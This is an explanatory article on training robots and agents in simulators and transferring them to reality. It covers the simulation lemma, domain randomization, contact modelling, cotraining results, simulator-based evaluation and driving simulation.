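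More simulated data doesn't always help. In *FetchMan* (2026), a humanoid learns to walk to an object and pick it up by imitating simulated demonstrations. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the success rate from 40% to 67%, but the rate stayed at 67% with 150,000. With 100 test runs, the standard error is almost five percentage points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The tests were run in simulation, so the reality gap can't explain the plateau. *FetchMan* attributes it to the programmed demonstrator, whose movements would need smoother and more varied transitions. A survey, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), found a related problem in InternData-A1, a large simulated dataset in which many of the motions cluster in a small region and largely repeat one another.

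A simulator for general manipulation must also model many materials. *VIRAL* (2025), which covers sim-to-real training for humanoids, identifies engineering effort as the bottleneck. Modern simulators can in principle model scooping rice or cutting garlic, but someone has to tune the material properties for each scene until they match reality. A general household robot would need such tuning for the stiffness of every garment and the friction of every oil stain. *SimWeaver* (2026) shows that this effort can produce fabric-handling policies that transfer to real robots without further training. Contact between the gripper and thin cloth remained a major obstacle. The developers got around it by shrinking the zone in which the simulator computes contact as the gripper closes, which stops the cloth from jittering.

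Bharadhwaj's conclusion holds for today's simulators, at least for soft materials and tight contact, but the recent results for rigid objects count against it. His condition about human preferences is harder to meet by improving the physics, because a simulator can compute where a folded shirt ends up, but the shirt's owner still has to specify how she likes it folded.

### How most practitioners combine the two

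Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Allen Institute project, and Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics company Skild, think enough variety in simulation can prepare robots for the real world. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed don't share their optimism about manipulation. But nearly every company that makes a humanoid teaches it to walk in a simulator, so most of the field takes a position in between.

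Engineers usually work in a cycle, which the survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes in detail. They build a simulator and use measurements to bring it closer to the real robot. They then train a policy with domain randomization, test it on hardware, and use the failures to adjust the simulator or the policy. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* also concludes that policies trained in simulation often need randomization, measured parameters, a digital copy of the real scene or a final round of training on real data.

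Real demonstrations and simulated practice can also be combined in the same training run. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues treat simulation as a supplement to real robot data in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*. Demonstrations can make simulated practice more efficient. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot learned to hammer a nail. Rewarding only the finished job didn't work, because a robot that moves at random almost never drives in a nail. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, the robot learned an awkward technique after 50 hours of training. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours.

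Some researchers who train mainly on real data use simulators for testing. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), including Levine, turned to simulation in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* because testing general policies on real robots doesn't scale and is hard to reproduce. Genesis AI, which builds a simulator, describes the same choice in *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics*. The company originally hoped its simulator would solve the shortage of training data. It now puts evaluation first, because collecting real data has proved affordable in the short term and simulated behaviour must match real behaviour before it is safe to train on. A company that sells simulation has little reason to play down its value for training, so this account is more persuasive than a similar one from a competitor.

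Whether simulated scores rank policies correctly depends on the task. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that they have tracked real performance in visual navigation, while studies of manipulation have had mixed results. It suggests that the physics of interaction matters more when a robot has to handle objects than when it only has to navigate.

### The points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how much simulator error a trained agent can tolerate. Krishna and Pathak expect wide variation in training to cover most of that error. Variation works well when the simulator has the wrong value for something like a coefficient of friction, because the true value probably lies somewhere in the range used in training. It helps much less when the simulator lacks the relevant physics. For example, if the simulator can't represent sticky dough, varying the friction across a million simulated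 kitchens won't expose the agent to it.

Both camps accept that a simulator needs some real measurements, but they disagree about how many cases a few measurements can cover. World Labs reuses one set of recordings for thousands of simulated variations, while *VIRAL* describes separate tuning for each material. If ten recordings can calibrate a simulator for a whole wardrobe, it saves a great deal of real-world recording, but it saves none if each new garment takes as many recordings as teaching a robot to fold it directly.

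Computing cost matters most for molecules. Hassabis hopes that, after one large initial investment, learned simulators will need little computing for each step. Critics reply that these simulators are only as accurate as the calculations or experiments they learned from. Developers of robot simulators face a milder version of the cost problem, since they must divide computing time between making the physics more detailed and giving agents more practice with the existing physics.

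The last dispute is about how quickly agents can practise in the real world. A thousand robots could record 3,500 hours, the size of the largest open dataset, in three and a half hours. Such fleets are more plausible than they used to be because robots have become cheaper. Levine told Patel that the robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, and that the arms at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000 each. But Pathak describes a chicken-and-egg problem in Understanding AI: robots must be useful before customers will deploy them in large numbers, and making them useful probably takes a lot of data. In chemistry, more equipment lets a laboratory run more reactions in parallel, but it doesn't make an overnight reaction finish sooner.

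## How much simulator error a trained agent can tolerate

Real-world practice is slow to collect, so developers need to know how wrong a simulator can be before training in it stops being useful. The standard worst-case result in reinforcement-learning theory is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It limits how far a policy's score in a simulator can differ from its score in reality when the simulator gets every step slightly wrong. The gap is often smaller than this limit, but training tends to widen it towards the limit.

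### The simulation lemma

Take a fixed policy and a simulator whose rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1 per step. For each state and action, the simulator and reality may assign different probabilities to the possible next states. Adding up the absolute differences gives the L1 distance, and e is the largest such distance over all states and actions. If e is 0.001, at most 0.05% of the probability is on the wrong next states, or one step in 2,000. The lemma, in the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it, is

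$$\big|V_{\text{real}}(s)-V_{\text{sim}}(s)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\gamma e}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where V(s) is the policy's expected total reward from state s and γ is the discount.

The proof uses the fact that the total from any state is the reward now plus γ times the expected total from the next state. The rewards are the same in both worlds, so subtracting one total from the other leaves

$$V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}=\gamma\,(P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{sim}})V_{\text{real}}+\gamma\,P_{\text{sim}}(V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}),$$

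where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. The first term is the cost of going to the wrong next state. No total can exceed 1/(1−γ), so misplacing e/2 of the probability changes the expected total by at most e/(2(1−γ)). The second term is the difference that remains from the next state onwards. If Δ is the largest difference in any state, then Δ ≤ γe/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the lemma. The factor 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count, appears twice because an error can happen at any of those steps and can cost all the reward still to come.

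With e = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, a perfect policy's total reward is 100 and the error bound is about 5. With γ = 0.999, the total is 1,000 and the bound is about 500. Lengthening the horizon tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 steps, therefore raises the possible error from 5% to 50% of the maximum reward. For a robot that acts every 0.02 seconds, these horizons are only 2 and 20 seconds.

Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts because it keeps adding newly misplaced probability even when most of it is already in the wrong place. Their tighter bound gives about 4.7 and 333 for the same example. They also describe a case that reaches the bound exactly, which can be illustrated with a robot that earns 1 per step while standing and nothing once it falls, because it can't get up. If the simulated robot never falls and the real one falls on average once in 2,000 steps, the simulated score is 1,000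 and the real score is about 667, a difference of about 333.

The guarantee is weaker for a policy trained in the simulator, because the simulator may score that policy too high and a better one too low. Lobel and Parr show that the trained policy can fall short of the best real-world policy by twice the bound, or about 9 points out of 100 in the short example and 667 out of 1,000 in the long one.

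### Why real tasks are often kinder

The lemma assumes that each error can lose all the reward the policy would still have earned, but a robot with feedback usually corrects small errors. If a simulator misplaces a robot's hand by one millimetre per step, always in the same direction, the uncorrected error reaches a metre after 1,000 steps. If the controller removes a tenth of the accumulated error at each step, the error levels off at about a centimetre.

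Contact can also erase errors. A mug that lands slightly too fast still comes to rest on the table, because friction and impact absorb the extra energy. Random errors also partly cancel. A thousand one-millimetre errors in random directions along a line typically add up to about three centimetres. This cancellation helps less with simulators, because a wrong friction coefficient shifts every step in the same direction.

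The L1 distance is also a poor measure for continuous motion, because it measures how much probability is in the wrong place but not how far away that place is. If a deterministic simulator puts a hand one micrometre from its real position, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible value, and the lemma guarantees almost nothing, even though the error wouldn't affect a policy for picking up a mug.

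Some experiments support this more hopeful view. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) tested whether policies trained in one physics engine work in another with different numerical errors. Transfer succeeded in some cases, although the researchers had expected it to fail. The tests were all run in simulation, so they could not reveal errors that all the engines share.

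According to *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024), directly transferring a policy to the real world generally fails when the task demands much more accuracy than the simulator has. The policy may still learn how to explore. For example, if a simulator misplaces a hole by five millimetres, a robot can't learn from it to insert a peg with one millimetre of clearance, but it can learn to bring the peg close and try different positions. The robot can then learn to complete the insertion through real trials.

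### Why optimization makes errors worse

Training selects policies for their simulated scores, so it favours policies that the simulator overrates. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in reality and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount, typically five points. The policy with the highest simulated score will on average be overrated by about 16 points. Reinforcement learning can lead to larger overestimates than selection alone, because it also adjusts the policy step by step to raise the simulated score. The simulation lemma still holds, since it covers every policy, but the trained policy may be much closer to the worst case than a policy picked at random.

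*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, documents some clear cases of simulator exploitation. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, keeping the ones that swam fastest. His physics engine used Euler's method, which calculates each step from the speeds and forces at its start. For a simple spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

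$$1+(\omega h)^2,$$

where ω is the spring's frequency in radians per second and h is the time step. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which is easy to miss. If the spring vibrates ten times faster, the growth is 1% per step and the energy doubles in 70 steps. Some of Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the energy that the integration error created drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

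Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the long steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed the cells out, which added energy that had no physical source, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers fixed this by adding damping, requiring larger bodies and changing how the program chose the time step. Both cases involved evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but the selection pressure is the same. In another of Sims's results, tall creatures earned a high score for speed by falling over, which is physically possible, so the fault was in the score instead of the simulator.

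A learned simulator can have the same weakness if its training data leave out failures. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of recorded walking with no falls. They accurately predicted recordings kept back for testing. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. The policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those a working policy reached. This fits a second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which adds a term for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

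Developers can block an exploit once they know about it. *IndustReal* (2023), a paper on training robots for assembly, checks how deeply simulated parts sink into each other. One version ignores the reward from any episode with an overlap above one millimetre. The most effective version also gives less weight to episodes with overlaps below that limit. Such a check works only for errors that developers can detect in the simulator.

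Simulator errors that make a good action look bad are harder to notice than errors that make a bad action look good. When a policy exploits an action the simulator overrates, it fails in the real world, but a policy never tries an action the simulator underrates. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, give the example of a shop that sells out of everything it orders, so its sales records can't show whether a larger order would also have sold. They prove that when a simulator is slightly out of date, the loss is at most proportional to the change in the real system. If the only change is that an action the policy never takes becomes the better choice, the loss can grow with the square of the time the system runs.

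### Domain randomization

Domain randomization makes it harder for a policy to rely on any one simulator's errors. Researchers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors as early as 1995, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021). Current methods mostly vary the simulator's own parameters. Developers first build and calibrate a simulator, then choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass or motor delay. At the start of each episode the program draws a value from every range and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The policy doesn't see these values. Training looks for the policy with the best average score,

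$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],$$

where ξ is one set of parameter values, ν is the distribution they come from and J is the policy's expected total reward in that simulated world. Developers can then use the policy on the real robot without further training.

The benefit depends heavily on whether the policy has memory. Suppose half the simulated floors are slippery. A fast gait earns a reward of 1 per step on a good floor and nothing on a slippery one, where the robot slides in place. A slow gait earns 0.6 on both. A policy that can't tell the floors apart averages 0.5 per step with the fast gait and 0.6 with the slow one, so it learns to go slowly everywhere. A policy with memory can go fast for ten steps, detect whether the robot's feet slip, and then choose a gait. Over 1,000 steps it earns 1,000 on a good floor and 594 on a slippery one, whereas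 the slow gait earns 600 on either.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when this succeeds without any real training data. They compare the trained policy with the best possible policy for the real system. If one of M simulated worlds matches reality exactly, the trained policy falls short by at most about

$$D\sqrt{M^{3}H\log(MH)}$$

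in total reward over H steps, up to a constant factor. D limits how many steps, on average, it takes to get from any state to any other. The loss grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer. Going from 100 to 10,000 steps cuts it almost tenfold. The policy needs memory for this result, because it has to work out which world it is in. It also needs to be able to recover from what it tries. If one slip breaks the robot, testing the fast gait may cost the whole task, and the loss can grow in proportion to H.

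The first limit of domain randomization is that it can make a policy too cautious. If testing the floor is too dangerous, the policy with the best average performance across the simulated worlds walks slowly even on a good floor. Wider ranges make this more likely because they add difficult worlds the real robot will never meet. A related problem appears in the theory of Chen and colleagues. When parameters vary continuously, the main term of their bound is divided by the share of simulated worlds that are close to the real one. If a fifth of each range is close to the true value, that share is one in five for one parameter and one in 3,125 for five independent parameters. A bound this loose doesn't prove that the policy will be bad, but it is a reason to narrow the ranges with real measurements where possible.

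The second limit is structural error, since the theory assumes that one of the simulated worlds behaves exactly or nearly like the real one. In *PGDG* (2026), two-armed robots handled cardboard objects that the simulator treated as rigid. The real cardboard gave way at the surface and its edges became rounder, which reduced the effective friction and changed the direction of the contact forces. Unexpected slipping was the most common failure in the real trials. Even so, policies trained on simulated data that included recoveries from physical disturbances succeeded more often on all four tasks than policies trained only with varied positions. Randomization therefore doesn't guarantee success when the simulator leaves out some of the physics, but it can help when the missing effect resembles a disturbance the policy has practised, such as a slip.

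### Which errors matter

The proof of the simulation lemma indicates which simulator errors developers can ignore. An error in the next state affects the score only through

$$\delta(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[T_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)-T_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,V(s'),$$

where T is the probability of each next state s′. If δ is zero for every state and action the policy meets, the simulator gives the policy exactly the right score, however wrong its physics is. Researchers call a simulator value-equivalent to the real system when it is right in this sense for a given set of policies. For example, a simulator may get the rotation of a mug completely wrong. If the task is to put the mug on a shelf, every rotation is worth the same and the error has no effect. It does matter if the handle has to face outwards.

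The effect of a simulator error can depend on the task. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of simulated robot tests, found that PhysX, a widely used physics engine, sometimes reports a collision between an object and a thin wall when they aren't touching. In one test, a robot correctly placed a can in a basket, but the engine then detected a false overlap and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step. For one policy, such events appeared in 40 of 44 failures on five tasks with thin-walled containers, but in only 12 of 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. Correcting a numerical threshold in the engine raised the policy's success from 89 to 98 out of 100 episodes.

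When the researchers placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, it flew out in 91% of cases in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo with its default settings. MuJoCo removes overlaps gradually, and that softness can also let a simulated part slide into a hole too tight for it. A developer can choose the engine whose errors are harmless for one task, but a general agent needs contact simulation that works for both baskets and tight insertions.

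Each new task also reduces the simulator error an agent can tolerate. Suppose a pushed cup can stay upright, tip over on the table or fall to the floor. If the only task is to keep the cup on the table, the simulator needs the right probability of a fall, but it can split the remaining probability wrongly between the other two outcomes. A second task, keeping the cup upright, requires the right probability of that outcome too. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the third must then also be right. In general, with n possible outcomes, n − 1 sufficiently different tasks require every probability to be right. Household tasks overlap, and none of them depends on the position of every atom, so a general agent doesn't need a perfect simulator. But its developers can't ignore an error just because it is harmless for the tasks they have tested.

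Even for a single task, developers can't easily calculate δ in advance, because it depends on real transition probabilities they may not know and on the policy, which changes throughout training. A simulator error that is harmless to the final policy may still prevent training from reaching that policy.

### The same framework for language-model agents

Language-model agents that use software tools are also trained and tested in simplified environments. In the position paper *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose using roboticists' categories to describe how these environments differ from real use. Their main example comes from an earlier study of requests in several languages. When the requests were in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose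 the right tool but entered a value in Chinese where the software expected English.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a test by an overlapping group of researchers, measured all four categories. It tested 21 models on 199 tasks, to which the researchers added 22 kinds of disturbance based on reported software faults or published studies.

| What differs | Example for a robot | Example for a language-model agent | Typical loss of accuracy |
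|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Noisy sensors | Typing errors, rephrased requests | Under 5 points |
| Action | Delayed motors | Two tools with the same name | 10–20 points |
| Transition | Wrong friction | A tool that times out | About 30 points |
| Reward | A score that omits part of the goal | Misleading names and cost information | About 40 points |

The small loss for observations applies only to the disturbances in this test, since changing the language in the earlier study did far more harm. The "reward" category also fits loosely, because its disturbances alter the tool descriptions that the agent reads and could equally count as observation errors.

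The researchers then applied domain randomization to a three-billion-parameter model, training it on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but no failed tool calls. Accuracy on undisturbed tasks stayed at about 64%. The accuracy lost to misleading descriptions fell from 45 to 33 points, and the loss from failed calls fell from about 32 to 23 points. The retrained model gave up less often after an error message. As with the cardboard objects, training on some kinds of disturbance helped with another, but about three quarters of the loss remained.

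These "real" conditions are themselves artificial. The models tested are also well behind current ones, and apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, none has more than 32 billion parameters. *AgentRobustBench* covers only single requests, with at most one injected tool failure each, so it can't measure how errors build up over a long job, where the simulation lemma's bound on the loss is largest.

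## What has transferred from physics engines to robots and cars

Engineers have been moving policies from simulators to real machines long enough to learn which simulation errors matter. Policies for walking and drone flight often work outside the simulator, but those for dexterous hands and cloth transfer less reliably, partly because of how physics engines calculate contact. Driving simulators must also predict what other people will do, which is another source of error.

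### How a physics engine handles contact

When a foot presses on the floor, atoms in the two surfaces repel each other, and microscopic bumps catch and bend as the surfaces slide. Nobody can simulate this directly at the scale of a robot, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026). Physics engines instead reproduce the two main results: solid bodies don't pass through each other, and rubbing slows them.

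Most robot engines treat bodies as rigid. They find where two bodies touch or nearly touch, and replace the area of contact with a few points. At every time step, the engine looks for contact forces f that satisfy

$$v^{+}=v_{\text{free}}+G f\,\Delta t .$$

Here v_free is the velocity the touching points would have without contact forces, v⁺ is their velocity at the end of the step, and Δt is the length of the step. G describes how much a force at one point changes the velocity at all of them. The engine knows neither f nor v⁺ in advance, so it needs two more rules for each point in contact:

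$$0\le f_n\perp v_n^{+}\ge 0,\qquad \|f_t\|\le\mu f_n .$$

Under the first rule, neither the pushing force f_n nor the speed v_n⁺ at which the surfaces separate can be negative. The symbol ⊥ means that at least one of them must be zero, so two surfaces cannot push on each other while moving apart. The second rule limits the friction force f_t to the pushing force times the coefficient of friction, μ. If the surfaces slide, friction acts at its limit and opposes the motion. For example, a one-kilogram box on a table with μ = 0.5 can resist a sideways push of up to 4.9 newtons. A push of 3 newtons does not move it, and a push of 6 newtons accelerates it at 1.1 metres per second squared.

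Solving these rules exactly for many contacts is difficult, so engines simplify them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, compares the simplifications. Bullet and PhysX replace the cone that limits friction with a pyramid. If the pyramid has four sides and fits inside the cone, friction is up to 29% too weak in some directions. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that Bullet's solver may also stop after a fixed number of iterations and return an unfinished answer.

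MuJoCo and Drake, an engine used mostly in research, change the rules so that a solver can reliably find the best solution. The change has a side effect. A touching point that slides at speed ‖v_t‖ must also rise from the surface at a speed of at least μ‖v_t‖, so a sliding object floats at a height of about

$$\Delta t\,\mu\,\|v_t\| .$$

With μ = 0.5, a time step of two milliseconds and a sliding speed of one metre per second, the gap is one millimetre. Beker and colleagues also describe creep, in which an object that should stay still slowly slides. If a held mug creeps at one millimetre per second, it moves two centimetres in a 20-second grasp.

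Even when an engine follows the rules of rigid-body mechanics exactly, those rules may not determine the contact forces. A rigid table that weighs 400 newtons can stand with 100 newtons on every leg, or with 150 on two diagonally opposite legs and 50 on the other two. The table stays still in both cases, so the equations allow both. In a real table, tiny deformations determine the forces, but in a simulator the forces depend on the solver. This matters for a robot hand, because a finger that presses too lightly will slip.

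*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) concludes that some common approximations "can severely widen the reality gap". Abuelsamen reports that, in the paper's tests, several solvers produced false jamming forces when many contacts held an object still, and the same solvers failed on stacked cubes of extremely unequal mass. A hand holding a light object presents both difficulties, because it has many lasting contacts and its fingers are much heavier than the object. Walking is easier to simulate, at least on flat ground, where the choice of contact model and solver hardly affected how well a simulated four-legged robot kept to its commanded speed. Differences appeared on rough, slippery terrain.

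### Effects that engines leave out

Physics engines for robots also omit effects inside the robot. The table draws on Aljalbout and colleagues' list of these effects and includes simple calculations of the size of two.

| Effect | What a typical engine assumes | What happens on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deformation | Rigid limbs and objects | Limbs bend under load, and soft objects change shape in the grip |
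| Backlash, or play in the gears | Perfectly fitting gears | Half a degree of play at the shoulder moves a hand 70 cm away by about 6 mm |
| Battery sag | Constant voltage | The motors have less torque available during hard acceleration |
| Actuator delay | Motors respond at once | With a 20-millisecond delay, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 2 cm before the command takes effect |
| Wear and heat | Parts that never change | Friction, stiffness and motor performance drift over time |

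Developers can add some of these effects without changing the engine. An actuator delay needs only one extra number, and a simple model of motor friction needs a few. Wear is harder to model because an earlier measurement may no longer be right. The filters and safety limits in motor controllers are also hard to model because researchers usually can't inspect the manufacturer's software. Simulating an object that deforms takes the most computation, because the engine has to track how the whole body changes shape instead of just its position and rotation.

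### Drones and walking robots

A racing drone touches nothing during a successful flight, so its simulator doesn't need to model contact. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a drone trained mainly in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors in motion and sensing. Swift raced on a course it had practised, so the result shows that a simulator can support champion-level skill at one well-defined task, but not that the drone could race on any course.

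When a legged robot walks, each foot touches the ground only briefly, and the policy can correct the robot's balance many times a second. The simulator's model of the motors can therefore matter more than its model of the floor. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification* (2025), Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues removed a motor from a small two-legged robot, clamped the motor to a table and recorded its movements. They used the recordings to set the motor's friction, damping and inertia in the simulator.

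The researchers trained one walking policy with these values and another with the original ones, then tested each in ten seven-second runs on the real robot. With the new values, the average distance travelled in the commanded direction rose from 1.12 to 1.64 metres, and the average unwanted turn fell from 109 to 27 degrees. The original simulator had no motor friction or damping, and neither policy was trained with domain randomization, so a stronger baseline would probably have narrowed the difference. In one case the original simulator was harder than reality, since an existing policy that walked on the real robot fell over in it.

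Full-size humanoids have since learned to do more than walk. Seo and colleagues' robots, for example, can dance. The dancing policies control only the robot's own body. When a robot has to pick something up, its policy also depends on the object, and the simulator needs an accurate model of the grasp.

### Hands, assembly and cloth

OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand, which Lee cited, is the best-known early success with contact. Presented in 2019, it showed that simulated practice could teach a real hand a difficult movement, but Lee's caveats about it were justified. The hand's best policy completed 60% of scrambles that needed 15 turns and 20% of the hardest ones, which needed 26, with only ten trials of each. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network learned only how to turn them. In those trials, the cube also contained sensors that reported the angles of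 its faces, which an ordinary cube doesn't have.

Training has become much faster since then. OpenAI's earlier policy for turning a solid block in a robot hand took 30 hours to train on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics cards. According to Abuelsamen, training for the same task in a later simulator took under an hour on one graphics card. Many researchers now train in two stages. They first train a policy using information that only a simulator can supply, such as the object's exact position and friction. They then train a second policy to copy the first using only camera images and joint sensors, which a real robot also has.

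Simulators have become faster, but their accuracy is still a concern. In one experiment that Abuelsamen describes, researchers fitted several models of a robot's motion and used each to prepare a policy for grasping. The policy from the most accurate model succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts, while the policy from the least accurate model failed every time, a large difference even for so few trials. But when researchers have identified why a transfer failed, the cause has usually been sensing or motors, and less often contact. This may partly reflect what they measure. None of the surveyed papers reports how far a simulated fingertip sinks into an object during a grasp, although contact quality depends on it.

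Researchers have also shifted towards training robot hands from human demonstrations. In 2023, 13 of the surveyed papers trained hands in simulation and four used demonstrations. In 2025, 22 of 34 papers used demonstrations. Better recording equipment and larger models both favour the newer method, so the shift doesn't prove that simulation failed. The two methods are difficult to compare because only 70 of the 113 papers give the number of trials behind their results, and the papers define success in different ways.

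Robots trained in simulation have learned to assemble selected parts. Aljalbout and colleagues include assembly among the tasks that have transferred, but developers often have to guard against engine errors, for example with the overlap check in *IndustReal*. A policy trained on one plug and socket may still jam on a tighter pair, because the clearance can be smaller than the engine's usual contact error.

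Simulating cloth requires modeling bending and stretching as well as contact. The *SimWeaver* policies transferred to real robots for specific fabric tasks, but there has been much less work on dexterous hands handling soft materials. Abuelsamen lists only one paper on dexterous hands devoted to deformable objects.

### How much simulated demonstrations help

Developers can train a robot on simulated and real data together. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), from Russ Tedrake's laboratory at MIT, measured the effects of doing so in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. A robot arm guided by two cameras had to push a flat, T-shaped block into a target position. A person controlled the arm to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones.

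The researchers trained policies with 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations and added either 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. They also varied how often training used each kind. The table shows successes in 20 real trials.

| Real demonstrations | Real data only | Best policy with simulated data added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 10 | 19 |
| 150 | 20 | No improvement |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture tested did better than real data alone. The figures for the best policies are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of eight results. The samples are also small, and 14 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 85%. Even so, the gain is too large to dismiss. With 150 demonstrations, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in every trial, so the test couldn't detect further improvement.

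To find where the benefit levels off, Wei and colleagues replaced the real world with a second, more detailed simulator and ran 200 trials of each policy. They increased the simulated demonstrations to 4,000. Success rose at first and then flattened, at a level that depended on how many demonstrations came from the second simulator. In this experiment, the average error in the policy's actions followed

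$$\text{error}\propto N_{\text{sim}}^{-0.285}\,N_{\text{target}}^{-0.587},$$

where N_sim is the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations and N_target the number from the simulator that stood in for reality. Doubling N_target cuts the error by 33%, while doubling N_sim cuts it by 18%. A developer would therefore need about four times as many ordinary simulated demonstrations to get the same reduction as from doubling the target data. Even that exchange rate may be too generous for large datasets, because the benefit appeared to shrink as N_sim grew.

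The ordinary simulator ignored the block's inertia, and removing the difference in physics between the two simulators improved the policy's performance by 15.5%. Making the simulators look identical slightly reduced performance, because the policy needed different actions in each simulator and the images no longer showed which one it was in. Performance recovered when the researchers added a label identifying the environment.

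The best policies in the experiment benefited from simulated data even though they could tell it from real data, which complicates Levine's argument that simulated data loses value when a model can recognise it. On the real robot, one policy's actions mostly resembled real demonstrations, although its training set contained ten times as many simulated ones. It seems to have used the simulated demonstrations mainly in positions that the real ones didn't cover. Once simulated demonstrations fill those gaps, adding more helps little, which would explain the plateau. The study covers one pushing task, so its exponents shouldn't be applied to folding or assembly.

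### Whether simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can also help developers choose between policies they have already trained. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tests how well this works for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers tested five such models on nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and repeated the tests on a real robot arm, varying the lighting, the arrangement of objects, the wording of instructions and the objects themselves. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones.

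The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.40 for SIMPLER (Li and colleagues' simulator), 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. VLA-Arena's correlation was 0.99 when the researchers changed the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the appearance of the scene. With only five models to compare, a single correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so small differences between the simulators mean little.

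Training the models briefly on data from REALM raised its average correlation to 0.88, probably because a model without this training can fail just from seeing an unfamiliar simulated scene. But too much of this training would hide real weaknesses, because the model would memorise movements that work in the test.

*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for its own simulator on three tasks. A developer could use a simulator like this to discard the worst policies, but would still need real trials to choose between the best two.

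### Driving and simulated people

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has used simulation on a much larger scale than any robotics laboratory. Lee writes in Understanding AI that by 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a simulator used to both train and test the driving software. Waymo (2026) announced that it has since added a neural simulator that generates camera and laser-sensor data.

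An ordinary car's physics is easier to simulate than the behavior of the people around it. The simplest way to simulate other drivers is to replay recorded traffic, but recorded drivers can't react. If the simulated car brakes a second earlier than the real one did, the car behind may run into it. A simulator can instead give other drivers rules for reacting, but the rules may be wrong. Suppose every simulated driver makes room for a merging car, while one real driver in a thousand refuses. The driving policy may learn to push its way in, and a fleet that merges 50,000 times a day would meet about 50 drivers a day who don't give way.

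More self-play would fix this in chess but not in traffic, where copies of Waymo's software would learn to cooperate with one another without learning how an impatient commuter behaves. Recordings of people help, but people may behave differently around a robotaxi once they learn that it always stops for them.

Lee used this problem to explain why Waymo's cars had trouble with unusual traffic and with directions from police officers. When he wrote, the driverless service didn't use freeways, and he concluded that the software did not seem to have become superhuman. Waymo has since opened freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, as Jacobs reported in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*. By September 2026, Waymo served 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. It completed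 about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

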